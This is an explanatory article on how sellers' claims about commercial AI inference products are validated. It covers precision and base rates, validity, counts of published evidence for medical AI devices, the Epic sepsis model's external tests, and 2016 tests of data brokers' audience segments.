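# Commercial AI inference products: what sellers claim and what has been validated

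## What an inference product claims and how the claim can be tested

An AI inference product is commercial software that estimates something the buyer does not observe directly. Advertisers buy estimates of a web user's age or income, hospitals buy warnings that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and employers buy personality scores for job applicants. Most of these products use machine learning. A developer collects cases with known answers, fits a statistical model to them, and sells the model's output on new cases where nobody has looked up the answer.

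A product's target is what its seller says it detects, identifies or predicts. A data broker sells an audience segment, which is a list of browsers or devices under a label such as "women aged 25 to 34", and the target is the age and sex of whoever uses them. An antivirus program gives a malware verdict by labeling a file malicious or clean, and the target is what the file would do to a computer if somebody ran it. A camera system reports a face match between a passer-by and a particular person on a watchlist, and the target is the passer-by's identity.

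Daily use reveals few of the errors these products make. An advertiser who buys an audience of "women aged 25 to 34" that is mostly middle-aged men will still see some clicks and sales, and has little to compare them with. To find the errors, a tester needs ground truth, meaning reference answers from another source, such as a survey panel whose members state their age, a laboratory analysis of each file, or photographs of people whose names the tester already knows. Where ground truth for the target is scarce, developers often train and test on a proxy, which is a recorded quantity used in place of the target, such as a billing code for a disease. A product can then predict the proxy very well but the target badly.

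### What a sales claim has to specify

A testable claim gives the target, the population, the conditions of use and a performance figure. "99% accurate" gives only the figure. An imaginary seller of face matching might claim that its system recognises 95% of enrolled staff walking past a fixed indoor camera. The target is identity, the population is enrolled staff, the conditions are a fixed camera and indoor light, and the figure is 95%. The claim doesn't cover a crowd outside a stadium at night, and it leaves out how often the system mistakes a stranger for an employee.

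Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, also recommend that institutions state the time horizon and the role the output plays in a decision. For a malware verdict, far more errors are acceptable if the program queues suspicious files for an analyst than if it deletes them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, similarly advises researchers to draw conclusions only up to the most consequential level for which they have evidence. For example, proof that software extracts the right dates from a CV does not establish that it picks good staff.

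*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), proposes checking a claim by asking what exactly is claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. The first step is to classify what the claim is about as either a criterion, which can be measured directly (arithmetic accuracy, for example), or a construct, an abstraction such as intelligence, which cannot.

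Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their worked example. It is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score mostly supports the claim that an AI model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Extending the claim to specialised science in general takes more evidence, because GPQA covers three fields in one format. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that the same score leaves the claim of general graduate-level reasoning largely unsupported.

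The same questions apply to the products above. Suppose a broker claims that a segment contains women aged 25 to 34 and offers as proof a campaign in which the segment bought more shampoo. Even strong sales would not show that the people in the segment are women of that age, because the campaign measured only purchases. Or suppose an antivirus company claims to protect against new threats but tested its product on files that had circulated for a year. The company tested the right ability, detecting threats, but under the wrong conditions, because the files were no longer new.

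### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

The performance figure needs the most care because several measures have similar names, and a product can score well on one and poorly on another. The first four definitions below follow Google's machine-learning guide for developers.

- Accuracy is the share of all judgements, positive and negative, that are correct.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the product finds. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
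- The false positive rate is the share of cases without the target that the product wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of the product's positive calls that are correct. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
- The base rate is how common the target is among the cases on which a customer uses the product.
- Lift is how much more often the product's selection hits the target than a random selection would.

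Suppose a product with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens one million cases, of which 1,000 have the target. It finds 900 of those and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 900 of its 10,890 alarms are right, so its precision is about 8%. Its accuracy is 98.99%, because it also correctly passes 989,010 cases that lack the target. A program that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 99.9% without finding any of the true cases.

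The general formula, with b for the base rate, is:

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

Holding recall at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%, and changing only the base rate, gives the following.

| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 50% | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 98.1% | 90% | 9 |
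| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 98.9% | 99% | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 83 |

Accuracy and lift both rise as precision falls sharply, so a seller could truthfully advertise the product in the bottom row as 83 times better than chance even though eleven of its twelve alarms are false. Whether that makes it a bad product depends on the consequences of an error. Precision of 8% may satisfy an advertiser who pays a fraction of a cent to show an advertisement, but it should not satisfy a police force that stops somebody at every alarm. Lift also cannot exceed one divided by the base rate, so the maximum is 2 for a target that half the population shares, such as being female.

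Recall by itself is no more informative than accuracy, since a product that flags everything has 100% recall. Most products compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, and lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate. The ratio of recall to the false positive rate determines how much an alarm changes the odds that a case has the target. In the worked example the ratio is 90, so an alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to 90:999.

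Prevalence affects precision more than people expect. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the effect with a detector that scans share-index futures for the sudden price moves that follow economic announcements, using official release dates as the ground truth. On the 140 dates when the Federal Reserve issued a policy statement, every detection was real. On first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a US jobs report, 9% of detections were false. On a broader set of business days, about one in ten of which had inflation figures, 82% of detections were false. A user who averaged the precision from the first two sets would have expected 95.5% on the third. The actual precision was 18.3%, and the formula above predicted 17.7%. The detector's false positive rate was very high, at about 36%, but this was hard to see in the first two sets because they included few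 dates without an announcement.

Huang and colleagues studied one detector on one financial instrument, so their exact figures will not carry over to other products, but the same arithmetic applies. *HALLMARK* (2026), an evaluation of AI tools that look for fabricated citations, puts the precision of GPT-5.1 at 4% if one citation in 50 is bad, or about 24 false alarms for each real catch. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, one system's precision would be 57% and another's 13%, although the second, an ensemble, had looked like the better choice on the test set. Published validations often omit the precision figure a buyer would need to notice this. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the major validation studies of pretrial risk scores, which courts use when deciding whether to detain a defendant,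 typically report how well a score ranks people across all thresholds but rarely report its precision at the threshold in use.

### Three kinds of validity

All these measures show how often a product agrees with the reference answers (the ground truth), but not whether those answers address the right question. To assess that, researchers borrow the idea of validity from psychological testing. *Measure*, part of the voluntary AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three kinds. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, internal validity if other factors do not explain the relationship it found, and external validity if its results hold beyond the training conditions.

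Mukundan and colleagues describe a hypothetical employer with a model that predicts whether a new employee will stay for a year. The model has performed well on past employees. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer proposes to reject low scorers automatically. The proposal contains a forecast (this person will probably leave), a judgement of character (this person is not diligent) and a claim about policy (rejecting such people improves recruitment), but the validation covers only the forecast.

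Inferring diligence from when people leave jobs lacks construct validity. People also leave because of bad managers, poor conditions or better offers, and a record of leaving dates looks the same whatever the cause. More data of the same kind would not help, because when two explanations predict identical records, more records cannot show which one is true. The employer would need other evidence, such as a validated test of work on actual tasks, or would have to drop the word "diligence". NIST names "hireability" and honesty among the attributes for which developers construct proxies that need proof of construct validity.

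As an example of getting this right, Mukundan and colleagues point to software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and specialists' readings supply the reference answers. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review written for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) separate two tasks, defining a concept precisely enough to apply it and applying the definition correctly to each case. They use "validation" to mean anchoring a measurement to explicit, observable criteria rather than arguing informally that a proxy is reasonable. A seller who builds a diligence score on retention skips the first task but may still do the second very well, which is why the score can look so good in a test.

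Internal validity concerns whether a relationship in the developer's data is what it appears to be. One threat is confounding. For example, graduates of well-known universities may get better ratings from managers because people who already had advantages got both the degrees and the good assignments. Another threat is leakage, in which the data contain information that would not be available in real use and that inflates the score. Developers usually test a model on a random portion of the data held back from training, but this test can miss a flaw that runs through the whole dataset, because the held-back portion has the same flaw.

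In the hiring case, a failure of external validity is easy to miss. The employer has outcomes only for people it hired under its old recruitment process, but now wants to score everyone who applies. Its data may include no one like the applicants it used to reject. A change in base rate is also a failure of external validity, and its effect is the easiest to calculate if recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but they may change too. In Huang and colleagues' figures, recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and about 66% on the broader set of business days.

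### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The evidence for a product's claim can be, from weakest to strongest, the vendor's own figure, a vendor-funded study, a benchmark result, an independent test, or a study of the product in live use.

A vendor's own figure may well be correct, but buyers usually cannot see which cases the vendor chose, what threshold it used or what served as ground truth. Sometimes good evidence exists but is not public. For example, makers of medical AI must submit clinical evidence to get European certification, but *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) notes that the public cannot read it.

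A vendor-funded study at least has published methods, though it is unclear how much the funding biases the results. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a meta-analysis from 2024, found a recall of 94% in four industry-funded studies and 89% in eleven others, but the false positive rate was also higher in the funded studies, at 14% against 10%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and a lower alarm threshold would explain the pattern as well as bias would. The stronger reason for ranking vendor-funded studies low is that the vendor can influence which question they address.

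A benchmark is a fixed set of cases on which anyone can run a product, so it allows fair comparison between products. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which proposes a hierarchy of evidence for AI, says that benchmarks make products comparable but generalise poorly to real use. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, add that test cases leak into training data and that fixed cases don't capture how users behave or how conditions change. A benchmark's designers also choose its base rate, which is often far higher than the rate a customer will encounter.

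Independent validation means a test of the product against its stated target by people who neither sell it nor depend on its seller. An independent test can still be poor. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for rating claims about AI systems, treats independence as a qualification on evidence and separately assesses whether the test was large enough. With 95% confidence, 29 trials without an error show that an error rate is no higher than 10%, but it takes 2,995 to show that it is no higher than one in 1,000. Some sellers try to prevent independent tests. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose licence for an AI product prohibited any "test or review" of it until last-minute negotiations removed the clause.

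Studies in live use give buyers the most relevant evidence because they test the product with the real population, conditions and base rate. The best of them are randomised trials, which compare outcomes with and without the product. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) holds that benchmarks and observational studies typically support only descriptions of what happened in a particular sample. But if a trial finds that patients do better when doctors use a diagnostic program, the result supports the combination of program, doctors and hospital routine rather than the program alone, since the doctors may have been correcting its errors. Recall is also hard to measure in live use because somebody has to check the cases that the product did not flag.

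The order is rough because it mixes who ran the test with how closely the test resembled real use. A large independent laboratory test can be stronger evidence than a small pilot that the vendor supervised. No one seems to have published a count of how many products across the whole market have each kind of evidence. Counts exist only for some sectors, such as radiology, where Antonissen and colleagues found peer-reviewed papers for 66% of the 173 products on their list in March 2023.

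## Medical AI: how many products have published evidence

Medical AI products are easier to count than most inference products because many sellers need a regulator's permission or a formal certificate before they can sell them. Researchers can start from a list of products and look for the evidence behind each one. Several groups have done this for Europe and the United States since 2020. Their figures for the share of products with evidence range from 0.2% to 66%, mostly because the groups differed in what they accepted as evidence.

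### Radiology products in Europe

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) made the first count, in an earlier paper also called *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. They listed 100 products that by April 2020 had a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Then they searched for peer-reviewed papers that tested each product on patients from outside its training data. They found none for 64 of the products and a total of 237 for the other 36.

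To grade the papers, they adapted a scale that Fryback and Thornbury devised in 1991 for diagnostic imaging:

- Level 1: the software works technically, for example by giving the same answer twice, or looks feasible for clinical use.
- Level 2: the software is accurate on its own, as measured by recall or the false positive rate.
- Level 3: doctors diagnose differently, and ideally better, with the software than without it.
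- Level 4: the software changes treatment or follow-up.
- Level 5: the software changes how long or how well patients live.
- Level 6: the benefits to society justify the cost.

Only 18 of the 100 products had evidence at level 3 or above, but not every product needs evidence at that level. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think proof of accuracy may be enough for a program that only takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, and that further trials might mainly raise the price.

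Antonissen and colleagues repeated the exercise for March 2023. Their list had 173 products from 90 vendors.

| | 2020 count | 2023 count |
|---|---|---|
| Products with no peer-reviewed paper | 64% | 34% |
| Products whose best evidence is level 1 or 2 | 18% | 35% |
| Products with evidence at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 116 of 237 (49%) | 188 of 421 (45%) |
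| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |
| Papers with data from several centres | 30% | 41% |

The right-hand column covers the 421 papers that the second search added. "Independent" means that the vendor neither funded nor co-wrote the paper. The small falls in independent and prospective papers could be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement in either.

Much of the progress came from products that had been on sale for longer. Of the 85 products on both lists, 39% had a paper in 2020 and 81% had one in 2023. By subtraction, only about half of the 88 products new to the 2023 list had one. A hospital that buys a recently launched product is therefore less likely to find a published paper on it than the 66% average suggests. That average also includes products with little evidence, as 39% of all the products had between one and three papers.

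The amount of published evidence also varies by body part. Brain imaging had the most products, but most of them had low-level evidence or none, partly because many of these programs measure the volume of brain structures and are poorly suited to trials of patient outcomes. Chest imaging had the most products with evidence at level 3 or above. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection*, a 2023 review, found independent peer-reviewed papers for 7 of 21 products. Eight of the 18 papers were about a single vendor, Gleamer, and none showed that patients recovered better.

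### Devices authorised in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. By the end of 2025, the list included 1,430 devices, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues at the University of North Carolina published the best-known count in *Nature Medicine* in August 2024. They looked for clinical validation, which they defined as a test on real patient data, for the 521 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022. They found none for 226 devices, or 43%, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Among the devices with data, 144 had been tested retrospectively, on data from before the study began or before the device entered patient care, and 148 had been tested prospectively.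 Only 22 had been through a randomised trial.

The 43% figure comes from short public summaries, most of them written by manufacturers, but FDA reviewers may see thousands of pages about each device. Radiology accounted for more than half of the devices without data. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said in Medscape's *43% of AI Health Tools Fall Short on Public Data* (2024) that most of these radiology devices help to archive and transmit images, and that a developer could test such a tool on pictures of "cats and dogs and cars". Archiving tools make no inferences about patients, so the figure overstates the problem for products that do.

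The same count was generous about what qualified as a prospective study. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that if a doctor used a device on a patient and rated its usefulness from one to five, the team would class that as a prospective study. Such a rating may reveal a bad user interface, but it does not measure recall or precision.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices on the FDA list in August 2024. Of these summaries, 505 (56%) reported a clinical performance study, 218 stated that there was none, and 180 did neither. The 56% is almost the same as the share of devices with data in the *Nature Medicine* count, so the hundreds of devices added since 2022 do not seem to have changed that share much. But Windecker and colleagues classed only 41 of the 505 studies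 (8%) as prospective, while the earlier team put half of its validated devices in that group. The two device lists overlap heavily, so the teams probably used the word differently. Only 183 of the summaries gave a figure for recall, so a buyer relying on the FDA's public documents would usually not learn what share of cases a device finds.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figures, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They could link 34 of the devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to a registered clinical trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 28 of the 34 measured only accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit.

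Those numbers are best read as minimums. The team found trials mainly through registry links in the FDA's summaries, which would often lack links to trials that began after clearance. The team found trials this way for only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices, whereas Antonissen and colleagues found evidence at level 3 or above for nearly a third of the radiology products on sale in Europe. The lists and standards differ, but that probably doesn't explain a hundredfold gap. Even so, the true number could be many times higher than the three found among 1,357 devices and still be small.

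### Cleared, published and validated

A seller can truthfully call a product "FDA-cleared" or "backed by published research" even if no one has shown that it detects its target in a hospital like the buyer's. A product can have clearance, publication or validation without the other two.

Most AI medical devices in the United States get clearance, or permission to sell, through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The process involves some testing but does not require a prospective study in patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the older device may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of clearances can rest on very little clinical evidence. A device with no equivalent on the market can take the De Novo pathway, in which the manufacturer must prove that the device itself is safe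 and effective.

In Europe, the CE mark once required even less for low-risk products, which makers could certify without outside review. At least 32 of the 100 products in van Leeuwen and colleagues' count were in this class, and some vendors self-certified products similar to ones their competitors sent to an outside auditor. According to *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis*, makers had self-certified 24 of 26 AI products that read tissue samples under the old rules. Newer European rules move most of this software into classes that need outside review.

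Publication lets outsiders read the evidence, but a product without a paper may still have sound test results in its confidential certification files. A published paper may establish only that the software is feasible to run. More than half the papers in the European counts were funded by a vendor or involved a vendor's employee.

Validation depends on whether the test matched the seller's claim. No regulator's list includes that information, so every count above uses a substitute, such as a paper, a line in a summary or an entry in a trial registry.

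### Missing validation and recalls

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall database and found that devices with no reported validation were more likely to be recalled. Their odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. There were 182 recalls, involving 60 devices, and 109 of them concerned errors of diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

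A second study found a weaker link. Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall at any given time, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. There were too few recalls to determine whether the link is real.

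Recalls are also a crude measure of whether an inference is right. In Lee and colleagues' data, a product's odds of recall rose more if a publicly traded company made it than if it lacked validation. The researchers suspect that investors push such companies to launch early, though large companies may also sell more units and have more customers who complain. A recall also starts only when somebody notices a fault, so a program that misses a tenth of its cases may never be recalled.

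### The Epic sepsis model

The counts give little information about how products that hospitals already rely on perform when outsiders test them. The most thoroughly documented case is a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, whose electronic health records held about 41% of the US inpatient market in 2025. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff.

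Epic described the model's performance using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect model scores 1. The AUROC covers all possible alert thresholds, so it measures how well the model ranks patients but not how many alerts will be correct.

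Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test on 38,455 admissions that found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the threshold used in the test, the model had 33% recall, a 17% false positive rate and 12% precision. About 6.6% of the admissions involved sepsis, so these rates imply that the model caught roughly 840 cases, missed 1,700 and raised about 6,100 false alarms.

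Michigan was not unusual. A study of nine hospitals in 2023 found values from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two lowest came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common. Patel and colleagues pooled the independent tests of this model and of four others that Epic sells:

| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC in independent tests | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
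| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration model was almost exactly right, so vendors' own numbers are not always inflated. But a customer could not have known in advance which of the five claims to believe.

One problem with Epic's sepsis model was that its first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after the order partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion, so it may add little at the bedside. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this form of leakage as a possible cause of the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's, along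 with limited generalisability and the use of nonclinical labels as ground truth.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, this time broadly confirming Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86. The revised model beat the original at every site, and it still performed fairly well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Yet according to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

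A model with a good AUROC can still produce many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision ranged from 13% to 26%. To catch one case within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

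The 60% recall figure also excludes some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting these cases as misses would lower recall there to about 42%, though doctors may well have spotted many of these patients without the model.

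A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on how researchers define sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians its scores. Under three standard definitions of sepsis, the same 198,494 visits contained 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, and the AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. All three definitions are valid, one for research, one for public health surveillance and one for hospital quality reporting.

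Dutta and colleagues also broke the results down by type of visit. In about two thirds of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. They are easy to rank as low risk, which raises the overall AUROC. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases. It also fell to 0.75 when the team kept only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected. Using only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference under that definition.

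*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both a good and a poor result from the same 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. The good result, an AUROC of 0.86, came from giving each patient a single score, as most studies do: the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. But this method ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. It also favors the model because patients without sepsis tend to leave within hours, before the model has had much chance to be wrong about them.

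The team then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse looking at an alert wants to know. The AUROC dropped to 0.62 and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, an early false alert could block a later correct one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

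The 0.62 is at the low end of the reported results. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions over a 12-hour window and found 0.75 to 0.85. Tufts used a version that had not been tuned to its patients, and Tuttle and colleagues averaged the results across the hours of a stay, which may explain some of the difference. In all these studies, most alerts were false. None of them shows whether the revised model saves lives, which would be level 5 evidence.

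### Why diabetic eye disease was easier to validate

Software for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in Mukundan and colleagues' example of sound construct validity, had much stronger early evidence. They cite a retrospective 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues in which such a program achieved high recall and a low false positive rate against the judgement of ophthalmologists. IDx-DR, a product that the FDA authorised through the De Novo pathway in 2018, had stronger evidence still before it went on sale. Its maker ran a prospective trial in primary-care clinics, where staff photographed patients' eyes for the software and an outside reading centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. The product beat the accuracy targets the researchers had set in advance.

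Retinopathy products differ from sepsis products mostly in what they try to detect. Specialists sometimes disagree about the signs of retinopathy in an image, but several can grade the same image and agree on an answer. Sepsis has no such visible sign. The research definition that Wong and colleagues used counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a case that every doctor missed would be recorded as a healthy patient whom the model had correctly passed. An alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help create the case it predicted, although the researchers saw no rise in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced.

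Timing is also less of a problem, because a retinal photograph doesn't reveal whether the doctor already suspects disease. The software assesses each patient once, so researchers don't have to choose between scoring patients and scoring alerts, which gave different results at Tufts. A trial can also send every participant to the reading centre, including those the software passed as healthy, so researchers can measure recall directly.

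Breast cancer screening has some of the same advantages. Antonissen and colleagues highlight two large screening studies, MASAI and PRAIM, which appeared after their count closed, as high-level evidence from real use. They add that such prospective evidence remains rare elsewhere in radiology.

Even for retinopathy, the evidence covers a narrow claim. The IDx-DR trial was the seller's own, so it was not independent validation, although outside graders and targets fixed in advance left the company less room to influence the result. Mukundan and colleagues say the 2016 study supports using software on retinal photographs to detect disease serious enough for referral. A clinic would need further tests if it wanted software to guide treatment, or if its cameras and patients differed from those in the study.

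## Advertising: audience segments sold by data brokers

Audience segments should be easier to test than medical AI, because most people know their own age and sex and can tell a researcher. But no regulator approves segments or keeps a list of them, so researchers can't count how many have evidence behind them. Sellers also offer a very large number of segments. Geyik, Shen and colleagues (2016) report in *Towards Data Quality Assessment in Online Advertising* that their employer, the ad-buying company Turn, had more than 200,000 active data sources in its system. Published tests cover a tiny fraction of that number, and the best-known ones date from 2016.

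### How browsing records become a segment

A data broker gathers information about people and sells it to companies that usually have no contact with those people. For online advertising, brokers have relied heavily on cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A broker gets permission from many websites to store and read the broker's own cookie, which contains an ID number, in their visitors' browsers. When the same browser opens another participating site, the broker recognises the number and adds the visit to its record of that browser.

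The broker then guesses who is using the browser. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) gives the examples that visits to makeup sites suggest a woman and visits to retirement sites suggest an older person. Some brokers apply simple rules and others use machine learning, but they keep the details secret. To make the segment "males 25 to 54", a broker lists every ID number it believes belongs to a man of that age. The list doesn't record who is outside the segment, so a browser missing from it may belong to a woman, or the broker may know nothing about it.

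The broker sells the segment through a data management platform, which collects segments from many brokers and matches the brokers' ID numbers with those that other companies use. An advertiser selects the segment in a demand-side platform, a program that buys advertising space automatically. When a browser in the segment opens a page with space for sale, the program can bid to show the advertisement there. The broker earns a fixed fee per thousand impressions (an impression is one showing to one user), which averaged about $1.33 in Neumann and colleagues' figures.

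Errors can occur at every stage, and the advertiser sees only the segment's name and price. A cookie identifies a browser, so a family that shares a laptop produces one mixed record. The broker may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate record, or a platform may attach a correct label to the wrong browser when it matches ID numbers.

### The 2016 field tests

In the first of three tests, in early 2016, Neumann and colleagues asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's advertisement to men aged 25 to 54 in Australia. Each platform had 100,000 impressions and could choose its own websites and data. The measurement company Nielsen, which has its own survey panel and access to Facebook data, then estimated who had seen the advertisement. On average, 59% of impressions reached a man of the right age, with platforms ranging from 40% to 72%.

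The second test, in late 2016, checked the brokers' labels directly, without the ad-buying platforms. The researchers compared the labels with data from Pureprofile, a survey company whose paid panel members state their age and sex when they sign up. Over four weeks, they matched the panel's cookies with those on a large data management platform. They then counted how many of the cookies that a broker had labelled "male", for example, belonged to panel members who said they were men. The third test used the same method to check labels for interest in sports, fitness or travel.

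The table shows the average results. Lift is precision divided by the base rate. The main measure, which Neumann and colleagues call accuracy, is precision because it covers only cookies that a broker gave the label.

| Segment | Sellers tested | Precision | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 25–54, through ad-buying platforms | 6 | 59% | 26.5% | 2.23 |
| Men 25–54, brokers' labels alone | 11 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
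| Men | 14 | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Age 18–24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Age 25–34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Age 35–44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.78 |
| Interested in sports | 14 | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

The interest segments have the highest precision but not the highest lift, because their targets are common. A panel member counted as interested in sports if they played, followed or attended any sport, or wanted to read about one. The lift figures for interests are unreliable because the base rates come from other sources, which measured different things. For travel, the base rate is the share of Australians with a passport, but a panel member only had to say they wanted to travel or read about it. If more than 56% of people would say so, the true lift is below 1.30.

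In a small extra test of "fashion" segments, the lift depended heavily on the choice of base rate. Precision was about 32%. The researchers considered two base rates: the 41% of Australians who had recently bought clothes online and the 4.6% who read fashion magazines. Dividing precision by the first gives a lift of 0.8, and dividing it by the second gives 7. They used the midpoint of the two rates and got a lift of 1.4.

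Neumann and colleagues say they can only speculate about the gap between the platforms' 59% and the brokers' 24.4%. Platforms could pick websites that men tend to read and avoid the worst brokers. The two tests also used different ground truth. Nielsen, which graded the platforms' targeting, also sells age and gender segments. The researchers could not see which data each platform bought, so a platform might have targeted the advertisement with Nielsen's data.

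### Whether the brokers did worse than chance

The 42.3% figure for gender has become the best-known result. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), a study of government advertising on Google, cites it among evidence that brokers' demographic labels are "worse than a coin flip", which is probably too harsh a reading.

Labels assigned at random would still be right as often as the base rate. Precision well below the base rate therefore means that either the labels are worse than random or the base rate is wrong. Because this precision is an average across 14 brokers, a wrong base rate seems more likely. Neumann and colleagues used 50% because about half of internet users are men, but the relevant figure is the share of men among the panel members whose cookies the brokers had labelled. If that share was 42%, the brokers did exactly as well as chance.

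Precision for "male" was 51.4% in households without children and 37.2% in households with them. Neumann and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because larger families share devices, which is plausible. But if the panel members with children were mostly mothers, the smaller share of men in that group would also lower precision, even if the labels were no worse.

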